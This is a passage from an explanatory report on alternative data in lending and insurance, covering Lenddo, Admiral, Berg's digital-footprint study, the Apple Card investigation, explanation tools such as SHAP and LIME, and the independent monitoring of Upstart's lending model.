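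The score also gave friends a reason to make sure the borrower paid. Their own scores fell if the borrower defaulted and rose if the borrower paid on time. Fortune reported that Lenddo's default rates were similar to those in microcredit, but pressure from friends could have produced those rates even if the score predicted nothing. A bank that bought the score but didn't tie friends' scores to repayment might have seen more defaults.

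Stewart described a better test in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why your Facebook profile may be more important than your credit score*. He said Lenddo had deliberately lent to people it expected not to repay. This is a sound way to check a score, because lenders normally can't see whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Stewart said the data showed that the score worked, but a founder's assurance is weak evidence without the error rates, and Lenddo was about to start selling the score to other lenders.

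By early 2015, Lenddo had stopped making loans itself. Lenders could build its software into their own apps, where it could collect an applicant's contacts, text messages, call history, location, browsing history, installed apps and calendar. Applicants could also give it access to their Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and email accounts. The company used some of the same data to verify identity. To check a date of birth, for example, it looked at when friends wished the applicant a happy birthday and whether they did so every year.

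Much of this information was about people who had never applied for a loan. Lenddo claimed in 2015 to be analysing more than 120 million profiles, but had processed only about 5 million applications by 2017. Privacy International asked the company what it had kept about its customers' friends and received no answer.

Facebook obtained a US patent in August 2015 that describes several uses of a person's connections, including a simple rule for screening loan applicants. The lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's connections and continues with the application only if the average reaches a set minimum. This step ignores the applicant's own record, so scoring by association can lead a lender to reject someone because of other people's credit ratings. The patent is not evidence that Facebook ever offered such a service.

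Suppose two ethnic groups of equal size have average credit scores of 700 and 650, with a standard deviation of 80 within each group. Everyone has 100 friends, 80 from their own group and 20 from the other, chosen at random within each group. The average score of a person's friends centres on 690 in the first group and 660 in the second. Within each group, the standard deviation of these averages is only about 8, because averaging over 100 people evens out individual differences.

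| Rule (minimum 675) | First group approved | Second group approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own score | 62% | 38% | 0.61 |
| Average of friends' scores | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

In this invented example, the friends' average is almost a direct measure of ethnicity, although the formula doesn't include ethnicity. Real averages would overlap more, because people also choose friends with similar incomes and habits. But averaging still removes much of the individual variation within a group, so where friendships follow ethnic lines, a moderate gap in credit scores can become a very large one relative to the variation that remains.

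### Admiral's reading of Facebook posts

In 2016, the British car insurer Admiral announced an app, firstcarquote, that would assess first-time drivers by their personalities rather than their friendships. It would offer them a discount of 5 to 15 percent in return for access to their Facebook data. The app would take a single snapshot of the account and analyse posts and likes, but not photos. IBTimes UK's *Facebook posts used to calculate car insurance prices for new drivers* explained that it would give most weight to the previous six months but also consider older posts.

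The algorithm looked for signs that the driver was careful and well organized. IBTimes UK's *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool* reports that writing lists helped, as did arranging to meet friends at a set time instead of "tonight". Using words such as "always" and "never" instead of "maybe" counted against the driver as a sign of overconfidence. According to IT Pro's *Facebook bars Admiral from analysing users' posts to price car insurance*, exclamation marks may have mattered too.

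This inference has two steps, from writing to personality and from personality to accidents. Admiral called the second link proven and said it had matched its personality assessments to real claims. Finextra's *Admiral forced to pull plans to use Facebook posts to adjust car* noted that the company's website gave no further detail. Even if both links are real, the connection between writing and accidents may be weak. Suppose a measure of writing style has a correlation of 0.4 with carefulness, and carefulness has a correlation of −0.2 with accidents. If style is related to accidents only through carefulness, the correlation between style and accidents is 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08, so style accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in accidents. An insurer with enough customers can profit from a weak predictor, but it needs a great many claims to establish that the predictor works.

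Admiral stressed that the app would only lower prices, but discounts for some drivers can raise prices for others because the insurer also sets the starting price. If an insurer needs £1,000 per driver on average and half its drivers get 10 percent off, it has to set the full price at about £1,053. Drivers who keep their posts private then pay about £53 more than they would have without the scheme, unless it attracts enough safer drivers to cover the discounts.

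Facebook stopped the plan before any of this could be tested. Borrell (2016) reported in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts* that Admiral had intended to launch the app on November 2, 2016. Facebook concluded that the app broke a rule against using Facebook data to decide eligibility, such as whether to approve an application or how much interest to charge. Admiral prepared a reduced version in which anyone who logged in through Facebook got a standard discount and then answered the usual insurance questions.

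### What ten simple variables predict

The strongest evidence that online behavior predicts repayment comes from *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), which used no social-network data. It examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small loan, averaging about €318. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the claim to a debt collector and the purchase counted as a default. Among customers who had a credit bureau score, 0.9 percent of purchases ended in default.

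The researchers used ten variables that any website can collect, which they called a digital footprint:

- the type of device and its operating system
- how the customer reached the site, for example through an advertisement or a price comparison service
- whether the customer's settings blocked tracking
- the time of day
- the email provider
- whether the email address contained the customer's name, and whether it contained a number
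- whether the customer wrote only in lower case
- whether the customer mistyped the email address

The digital footprint alone separated defaulters from repayers slightly better than the credit bureau score did, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. A model using both reached 0.736. In the abstract of the 2018 version, Berg and colleagues claimed that the footprint equalled or exceeded the information in the bureau score, but in the journal version (2020) they claimed only that it matched it.

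No single variable dominated. Customers whose email address contained their name were 30 percent less likely to default. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income, so the digital footprint probably works partly by revealing income, which a lender could ask about directly. They found that the footprint was more than a stand-in for region, age, gender or time of purchase, a list that does not include ethnic origin.

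The shop was already using the footprint and the bureau score to decide who could pay later, and it refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent. The sample therefore contains few of the riskiest applicants, and both scores might have looked more accurate among all applicants. The purchases were also small, and customers had only weeks to pay. But the footprint predicted later changes in customers' bureau scores, which suggests that it is informative about longer-term borrowing as well.

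The study supports the general idea behind alternative data but weakens the case for reading people's messages. It proposes the footprint as a benchmark for scores that use more elaborate data. A firm that wants an applicant's contacts or posts should be able to show how much they add to a model that uses only the applicant's phone type and email address. Lenddo's reported default rates and Admiral's appeal to personality research don't show this.

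### Wrong data and chance patterns

The furniture shop observed its ten variables directly. Many lenders instead buy data from brokers, and an error in a broker's file can cost an applicant a loan. *Big Data* (Yu, McLaughlin and Levy, 2014), a report by the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, describes how fifteen of the group's staff requested their own files from four brokers. One broker, eBureau, sold a credit score and advertised an income estimate based on 375 variables.

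eBureau had the wrong income for seven of the fifteen people. It nearly doubled one salary and halved another. It also had the wrong education level for eleven. Files from two other brokers, Intelius and Spokeo, had the most errors, and one file mixed up three different people.

Fifteen colleagues at one organization are too few to estimate an error rate for the industry, and Spokeo's results are weak evidence about lending because the company told customers not to use its data for credit decisions. The brokers may also have shown the volunteers only part of what they sold to businesses. The eBureau result still matters because the firm sold that kind of estimate to lenders. For comparison, Yu and colleagues cite a 2013 federal study that found errors in 20 percent of ordinary credit reports, and errors serious enough to lower a score in 5 percent. People have a legal right to see and dispute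 those reports, but they may not know that a broker has a file on them.

A score can predict well on average despite such errors, since a noisy income estimate still contains some information about income. But it can misjudge a person whose salary the broker recorded at half the true amount. An auditor who checks only the model's overall accuracy would miss this, so someone has to compare the inputs with the facts.

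Testing many variables also increases the risk of false discoveries. If a lender tests 8,000 irrelevant variables one at a time at a 5 percent significance level, it should expect about 400 to look predictive by chance. Testing the finished model on borrowers who were not in the training data exposes most of these errors. A lender that skips that test may reject people because of chance patterns in the training data.

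### Gaming and self-censorship

People who know what a score rewards can change their behavior to suit it. Anyone who had read about Admiral's plan could have posted a few lists before asking for a quote. In *Social Media and Banks*, Brenger, Kühn and colleagues (2017) studied how Facebook users react to credit analysis of their data and concluded that people who feel spied on for profit respond by manipulating what they reveal. They advised banks to wait and let newer firms take the risk of losing customers' trust. Berg and colleagues point out that some parts of a digital footprint are harder to fake than others, since switching to an iPhone costs money and typing a capital letter doesn't.

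Lenddo argued that its data were hard to fake because a false account has no long history of exchanges with hundreds of people. That is probably true of casual fraud, but the same difficulty makes the score harder to audit. An outsider testing the score would have to either invent years of exchanges for made-up applicants or persuade real borrowers to hand over their accounts.

People may also change what they say. In *Facebook is right to stop Admiral insurance from using its data*, Jim Killock, director of the British campaign group Open Rights Group, warned that people would censor themselves in anticipation of future decisions, and that young drivers short of money might feel they had no choice but to join Admiral's scheme. He also feared decisions based on race, religion or sexuality. Likes and posts can reveal all three, and an algorithm could pick them up without anyone intending it.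 How people use a service can also differ by group. Yu and colleagues quote a Nielsen spokesman who said that Black consumers were 30 percent more likely than average to visit Twitter by mobile phone. The lenders kept their formulas secret, so we don't know whether any of their scores used that difference.

### People with no credit file

The best argument for alternative data is that it could help lenders assess people who have no ordinary credit score. When Yu and colleagues wrote, about 64 million US consumers had no credit history or too little for a score. A lender that turns them away does so because it lacks information about them, and many of them would repay.

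The German study offers some support. The shop had no bureau score for 15,591 of the purchases. These customers defaulted more often, at 2.5 percent, but the footprint separated good risks from bad ones as well as it did among other customers. Berg and colleagues caution that results from a rich country may not carry over to the two billion adults who lack access to credit.

Better prediction can change who gets credit without increasing how many people get it. When the shop introduced the footprint, defaults fell, but the proportion of customers who could buy on credit stayed roughly the same. Customers with a poor bureau score and a good footprint gained access, while those with a middling score and a poor footprint lost it. New data can also hurt people with no credit file. Yu and colleagues discuss proposals to add utility bills to credit files, which could give some of these people a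 bad score. Many poor households fall behind on heating bills in winter and catch up in summer, and some states required a shut-off notice before a household could get help with its bills.

The same report also examined seven products that relied on big data, most of which their sellers presented as alternatives to payday loans, and found that they still had annual rates in three digits. Spotloan, from the data company ZestFinance, charged 390 percent. A borrower with no other source of money may want such a loan, but it is far more expensive than the credit that better prediction was supposed to make possible.

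### New York and the European Union set limits

Facebook's platform rule stopped Admiral, but a company can change its own rules at any time. New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, began to set public rules. In June 2017, it ordered all life insurers in the state to disclose what outside data they used and how their algorithms weighed it. Mayer Brown (2019) lists what the department found, including local death and smoking rates, home ownership, credit information, education and court records.

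The New York Department of Financial Services sent life insurers a circular letter on January 18, 2019. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Department of Financial Services Addresses Use of External Consumer Data* (2019), the letter covered any data not directly related to an applicant's medical condition, except driving records, criminal history searches and a data exchange among insurers. Before using such data, an insurer had to establish for itself, rather than accept a vendor's assurance, that the data did not rely on race or another prohibited trait.

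New York's letter also required insurers to have actuarial support and "a valid explanation or rationale" for treating similar applicants differently. Life insurers could not rely on claims data alone, as car insurers could with credit-based scores, although a lenient examiner might accept a plausible explanation, such as that some applicants are more careful people. Insurers had to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons and the source of the information, even if a vendor considered its algorithm secret. The letter did not ban social-media data, and it left insurers to work out how to test for bias until New York issued further guidance in 2024.

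The European Union went further for credit. Its data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) urged lawmakers to specify which data lenders could and could not use. Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, sets such limits. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 18(3) limits a creditworthiness check to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders may get this information from internal or external sources, including the applicant, but social networks "shall not be considered as an external source". Article 19(5) forbids lenders to process personal data in credit databases that came from social networks.

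Under this wording, a firm like Lenddo, whose applicants handed over their accounts themselves, could argue that its source was the consumer, but the argument would probably fail because a list of friends is hardly information about someone's financial circumstances. The directive's preamble also states that lenders should not use information from social networks to assess creditworthiness. The law on digital footprints is less clear. A phone's operating system is not social-network data, but a lender would have to explain why it counts as a financial or economic circumstance. Applicants can also ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing.

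Member states had to pass the necessary laws by November 20, 2025 and apply them from November 20, 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. France and Slovakia were among those that met the first deadline, according to Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*. Corrections that the Council of the European Union circulated in July 2026 did not change the wording on social networks. Bandini (2023) explains in *European Union* that the old directive still governs agreements made before November 20, 2026.

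The new rules cover consumer credit, but not car insurance or lending outside the EU, where Lenddo did most of its business. At the end of 2017, Lenddo merged with a company that scored borrowers by personality tests. It then claimed to operate in more than 15 markets, including India, Kenya and South Africa, and still listed social networks among its sources. In Britain, two years after Facebook blocked Admiral, Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018) still explained to drivers how insurers use their public posts.

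## The Apple Card complaints and the duty to give reasons

On November 7, 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state. Hansson blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm, and a customer-service agent could not explain how the algorithm worked or why the limits differed. According to PaymentsJournal, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

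Apple had launched the card that August and advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. It supervises banks as well as insurers, and had written to life insurers about outside data earlier that year.

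### How the regulator compared women and men

In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services said it had reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who complained, and obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. Its analysts used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

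Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. But the spouses typically had different credit scores and often had different credit histories. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Lenders may treat a longer and more varied credit history as a sign of lower risk, even if the couple owns everything jointly.

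The regression is good evidence that Goldman Sachs treated women like men with similar records, but weaker evidence about disparate impact. Suppose a lender adds $4,000 to the limit of anyone with a mortgage in their own name, and 60 percent of male applicants but only 40 percent of female applicants have one. Women's limits would be $800 lower on average, but a regression that holds mortgages constant would show no difference between the sexes. The $800 gap could still be an unlawful disparate impact.

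The department did not publish the average credit limits for each sex, the variables it controlled for or the size of any remaining difference. It did not explain how it knew applicants' sex. It credited the bank with a compliance program designed to prevent disparate impacts, but it reported no search for a less discriminatory model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the gap was before the department controlled for those variables, or whether the bank could have reduced it.

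### Why lawful decisions still drew criticism

When the department asked about individual complainants, Goldman Sachs could point to factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, but it had not given the customers these explanations. The department noted that the law required the bank to explain denials, but not the limits it gave people it approved. Refusing a cardholder's request for a higher limit also counts as an adverse action, but Goldman Sachs made new customers wait six months to become eligible for an increase. It dropped the wait after the complaints.

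In June 2020, Apple and the bank started Path to Apple Card, which gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions, such as to pay on time and reduce card debt. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

The bank had also briefly tried alternative data. It offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let Apple share their Apple device purchase history and the payment methods they had on file. Approved applicants got a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the experiment after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

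### What an adverse action notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that this requirement is meant to prevent discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports and teach them about their finances. European Union law also gives applicants a right to an explanation, on a different legal basis.

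The reasons must be specific. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* explains that Regulation B does not let a lender simply cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to reveal its formula or say whether a value was too high or too low. For example, one of the regulation's sample reasons is "Length of employment." The rules also discourage giving more than four reasons, so lenders commonly group related variables under a standard phrase, called a reason code.

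A lender using a scorecard can find the reasons for a denial by subtracting the applicant's points on each variable from a baseline and listing the largest shortfalls first. Regulatory guidance allows more than one baseline, including the average for all applicants and the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

| | Payment record | Card balances | Age of credit file | Total |
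|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Average of all applicants | 70 | 42 | 25 | 137 |
| Average of those who just passed | 56 | 44 | 25 | 125 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | **20** | 12 | 5 | 37 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 6 | **14** | 5 | 25 |

The main reason is the payment record when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it is card balances when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, because many of those people also have late payments but make up for them elsewhere. Both answers are accurate. With three variables, the choice of comparison group only changes the order of the reasons, but with hundreds of variables it can determine which reasons appear in the notice.

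### Dividing up the prediction of a learned model

Because a learned model has no table of points to subtract, lenders use attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the variables. The best known uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed jointly.

Suppose a model gives a baseline applicant a 5 percent risk of default. Raising the card balances to the rejected applicant's level increases the risk to 9 percent. Shortening the credit file to the rejected applicant's level, with balances unchanged, increases it to 6 percent. Doing both increases it to 18 percent. How much each variable adds depends on which one changes first:

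| Order of changes | Added by balances | Added by short file |
|---|---|---|
| Balances first | 4 points | 9 points |
| Short file first | 12 points | 1 point |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 points | 5 points |

The Shapley values add up to 13 points, the whole difference between the two applicants. With more variables, the calculation averages over every possible order, and ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Software called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) therefore uses approximations and shortcuts. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives TreeSHAP, a method that makes the calculation practical for tree models.

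On a scorecard, the order in which features are added makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the earlier table. Shapley values for learned models therefore also depend on the choice of baseline.

Attribution also hides the combined effects of factors. In the example, balances alone add 4 points and a short file alone adds 1, so the other 8 points arise only when the two occur together. The Shapley calculation splits those 8 points equally, and a notice would list balances and the short file as separate reasons. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) says that existing tools cannot directly identify such interactions and that disclosing them could mislead people. If late payments count more heavily on large mortgages, an applicant who learns this might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

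An alternative method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), generates records similar to the applicant's and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving the closest records the most influence. The formula's weights are the explanation, which can be poor if the model is highly nonlinear near the applicant's record.

### Testing the explanation tools

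Blattner and colleagues at FinRegLab and Stanford tested whether such tools find the variables that matter. They used credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network from 44 variables, and two more complex models, a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, from 652. The complex models predicted default better, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86, versus 0.82 for the logistic regression and 0.80 for the small network.

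The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk exceeded 10 percent, which they treated as the cutoff for rejection. Five technology companies named four reasons for each rejection, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Four of the nine tools chose the variables with the largest positive SHAP values, which most increased the predicted risk. Two ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, so a variable that helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for rejection. The other three used LIME.

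Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named variables. If those variables explained the decision, the model should usually reject that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four variables in the rejected applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared the results with those for four variables chosen at random.

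| Method of choosing four variables | Complex models: look-alikes approved | Complex models: change in risk | Logistic regression: look-alikes approved | Logistic regression: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values did well, and LIME did little better than chance. On the logistic regression, LIME easily beat random choice and lowered the predicted risk more than SHAP did, perhaps because LIME's simple formula suits a model built on a weighted sum. A tool's success on a simple model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a complex one.

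Even good explanations covered only part of a decision. Improving the four variables named by the best tool would have brought just 15 percent of the rejected applicants below the cutoff on the complex models. Some applicants started far above the cutoff, and each variable contributes little in a model with hundreds of them. The test also held closely related variables fixed, although a real borrower who paid off a card would change several at once.

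The tools often gave different reasons for the same applicant. On the complex models, two tools that used positive SHAP values had an average of only 1.8 of their four variables in common. Two LIME tools had 0.3 in common. FinRegLab suggests that much of the disagreement comes from fine distinctions, such as whether a tool lists 30-day or 60-day delinquencies. Sorting the variables into 14 broader types of information raised agreement between the positive-SHAP tools only to 2.25 out of four. Sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but that scheme had only four categories, so many matches would have occurred by chance.

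The study didn't test finished notices. The credit bureau had masked the names of some variables, and few of the companies turned variables into reason codes for their clients. Grouping variables could make notices more consistent if the differences it hides are trivial, or less informative if they are important.

The researchers also asked companies to find each applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year. The plans for the logistic regression required 8 changes on average and would have won approval for 80 percent of applicants, while those for the boosted-tree model required 62 and would have succeeded for only 36 percent. About a third of applicants received a plan that included none of the four variables the same company had given as reasons for rejection. A notice that accurately explains a refusal may therefore be a poor guide to getting approved later.

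### The two federal circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. Blattner and colleagues note that the circular also told lenders to validate any after-the-fact method they use to explain a model, but did not say how to do so or how accurate the method must be.

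According to Multimodal, an AI vendor, Circular 2023-03 said that a generic reason such as "purchasing history" is too vague when the lender relied on behavioral data fed into a learned model.

NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* records that the bureau withdrew Circular 2022-03 on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that it should reissue guidance only if necessary to reduce the compliance burden. It is uncertain whether the withdrawal covered Circular 2023-03. The circulars only interpreted the law, so withdrawing either one would not change the statute or Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons. States can also act on bad notices, as Massachusetts did in its case against the student lender Earnest.

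### Whether explanations can serve as an audit

The reasons lenders must give for each refusal could sometimes expose discrimination. An applicant might learn from the notice that the lender used a forbidden trait. They might also learn that it rejected them because of someone else's debt. But detecting discrimination usually requires comparing how a lender treated different applicants, and a notice describes only one.

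Suppose a lender rejects 30 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants, all for high card balances. Every notice accurately gives the same lawful reason. The approval rates are 70 and 90 percent, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.78, but calculating it requires counting decisions by group, which a single notice doesn't show. The New York investigators had Goldman Sachs's reasons for its decisions on individual complainants, but they still needed data on nearly 400,000 applicants to compare women with men.

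A proxy for race can also have a neutral-sounding name. "Length of residence" is one of Regulation B's sample reasons, and a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the variable is a proxy. If two variables indicate race only in combination, an explanation that lists them separately may look harmless.

*Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, another chapter of the same textbook, cites research showing that a model can detect an explanation tool and cause it to give a false explanation. Tools such as LIME test a model on made-up records, which often look different from real ones. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to records that look artificial. The tool would then describe the harmless rule, but a count of real decisions would still reveal the disparity.

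Explanations are more useful to an auditor who has already found a gap. Blattner and colleagues used several tools to identify the variables behind the difference in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. They then reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of the top three variables each tool identified. The adverse impact ratio rose by 0.28 to 0.30 on average with tools that accounted for both a variable's importance to the model and its correlation with race. It rose by 0.18 with tools that left out importance, which usually did worse than a random choice of variables. Reweighting also changes everything correlated with the chosen variables, so the result doesn't prove that those three variables cause the gap. The more successful tools also required estimates of each applicant's race and access to the model's predictions, and a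 notice provides neither.

### Regulating complex models through simple descriptions

A regulator who distrusts explanations could instead allow only models simple enough to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares that policy with letting lenders use complex models and checking a simple description of each one. In the paper's theory, the lender wants the most accurate score, and the regulator wants something different, such as a smaller gap between groups. The regulator can see only how the score varies with a few chosen variables.

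They prove that the better policy depends on whether the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to describe with a few variables than the regulator's ideal model is. If it is, the regulator should allow a complex model and check the description. Suppose the two agree on everything except how heavily to count past delinquencies. A check on that one variable is enough, while limiting the model to five variables would discard useful information from hundreds of others. If they disagree about many subtle combinations of variables, the check may miss the problem, and requiring a simple model can be better.

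The theory also shows that a regulator concerned about disparate impact should check the variables that best predict group membership, even if other variables matter more to the score overall. Most explanation tools instead select the variables that account for as much of the score as possible.

The economists tried this on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built a boosted-tree model from 518 variables and approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85 percent. With no regulation, the approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for white borrowers than for minority borrowers. The regulator then picked five variables and dictated how steeply, on average, the score could rise or fall with each. The gap shrank to 0.9 points when the regulator picked the variables that best summarized repayment, and to about zero when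 it picked those that best predicted minority status. In the second case, the score remained a good predictor. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

This is a useful argument against assuming that a readable model is fair, but the comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, compared with 44 in the FinRegLab logistic regression. A well-built scorecard might have lost much less accuracy. The data also covered only people whom lenders had already approved, so the gap among all applicants could be different.

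The gain came from the regulator's power to change the score. Reading the description alone would have left the gap at 4.5 points. In one version of the experiment, the weight on the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been delinquent was 0.256, and the regulator cut it to 0.143. For a borrower whose share was 10 percentage points higher than another's, this lowered the predicted default risk by 1.1 points. The regulator needed the lender's data, an estimate of each borrower's race and its own model to choose such weights.

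## The independent monitoring of Upstart's lending model

Between 2020 and 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax similarly examined a model in everyday use at Upstart, which scores and prices personal loans for banks and credit unions. The firm had Upstart's data, estimates of each applicant's race and its own copy of the model. Upstart told federal regulators in 2020 that the model used more than 800 variables, including applicants' education and employment, and had learned from more than 9 million repayment events. Relman Colfax looked for variables that stood in for race, sex or age, and for an alternative model that would narrow the gap in approvals while predicting about as well. It found a candidate, but the firm and Upstart never agreed on how well an alternative had to predict.

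### From a no-action letter to a monitor

In September 2017, Upstart received the first "no-action letter" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In it, the bureau said it had no present intention of acting against the company under fair-lending law over its automated model. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model and share the results, some of which the bureau published in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model the company had designed for the comparison, at interest rates 16 percent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Relman Colfax notes that the bureau did not replicate the analysis.

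Even if the figures are right, the groups may not have fared equally. Suppose the traditional model approves 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.80. If approvals rise by 29 percent for white applicants and 23 percent for Black applicants, both groups gain, with new rates of 64.5 and 49.2 percent, but the gap between them widens and the ratio falls to 0.76.

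In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. Its staff had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted $30,000 to refinance student loans, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution, would have paid $1,724 more.

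Upstart replied that the group had made 26 requests over two and a half months using one person's credit report, and that changes to the report and the model explained about half of the differences. It also said the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. The group denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that time. Even by Upstart's account, about $1,750 of the Howard gap remained unexplained, and Howard's rank among the 26 is irrelevant to whether its graduates paid more than New York University's. Still, a few quotes for one credit report cannot show how the model treated Black borrowers in general.

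*Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a July 2020 review by Democrats on the U.S. Senate banking committee, explained how an applicant's college affected Upstart's score. Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admission-test score of their incoming students. The senators compared this to lenders' use of a college's loan default rate, a practice regulators had already criticized, because both methods judge applicants by other students' results.

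The Student Borrower Protection Center and the civil-rights organization NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Upstart that more than 95 percent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of its ranking. If the bottom half means the lowest four of the eight groups, this figure is less striking, because 88 percent of all colleges are in those groups in the senators' table.

The senators urged the CFPB to end the no-action letter. The bureau instead issued a second one in November 2020, on the condition that Upstart test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. By then, Upstart had replaced test scores with the average income of a college's graduates. It had also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one minority group. For example, if graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other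 colleges earn $50,000, the model treats a college in the first group at $44,000 like one in the second at $55,000, because each is 10 percent above its group's average. A college needs only 25 percent Hispanic students to count as Hispanic-serving under federal law, so many Hispanic-serving colleges got no adjustment.

Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its reports cannot show whether the grouping by test scores, which started the dispute, was discriminatory.

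### The terms of access

The monitor's powers came from a contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which the two groups and Upstart concluded on December 1. It required Upstart to supply the data the monitor needed and pay the monitor's costs up to $1.75 million, regardless of the findings. Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithm unless the monitor considered them reasonably necessary for the tests. The monitor had the final say on its reports, but it could not publish the specific results of any test.

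Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the groups promised not to sue it over its lending platform during the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and then sue over the platform, but they could not ask a court to enforce Upstart's promise. The monitor initially scheduled eight reports but published four.

The monitor had to follow an applicant through three stages. The learned model first predicts the risk that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. A pricing program converts these predictions into an interest rate. A third program approves the applicant if the rate is below the maximum that at least one suitable bank allows. A denial therefore usually means the rate was too high for every suitable bank. A bank's maximum also affects whether a disparity appears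 in approvals or in interest rates, because a bank with a low maximum denies applicants whom a bank with a higher one would lend to at high rates.

### Testing for stand-ins for race

Relman Colfax first tested how well the model's inputs predict an applicant's race. It trained two models to predict race from all of Upstart's variables: a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It compared both with predictions based only on each group's share of borrowers. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions for a group that are correct with the share of the group's members that it identifies. A perfect model scores 1. The monitor later ran the same test for sex and age.

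| Trait to predict | Guessing from group shares | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, though it named no cut-off. It then checked whether a few variables did most of the work, using a measure called information value, which builds on the weight of evidence in scorecards. For each bin, the tester takes the difference between the two groups' shares and multiplies it by the logarithm of their ratio, then adds up the bins. If 57 percent of one group and 43 percent of the other have some yes-or-no trait:

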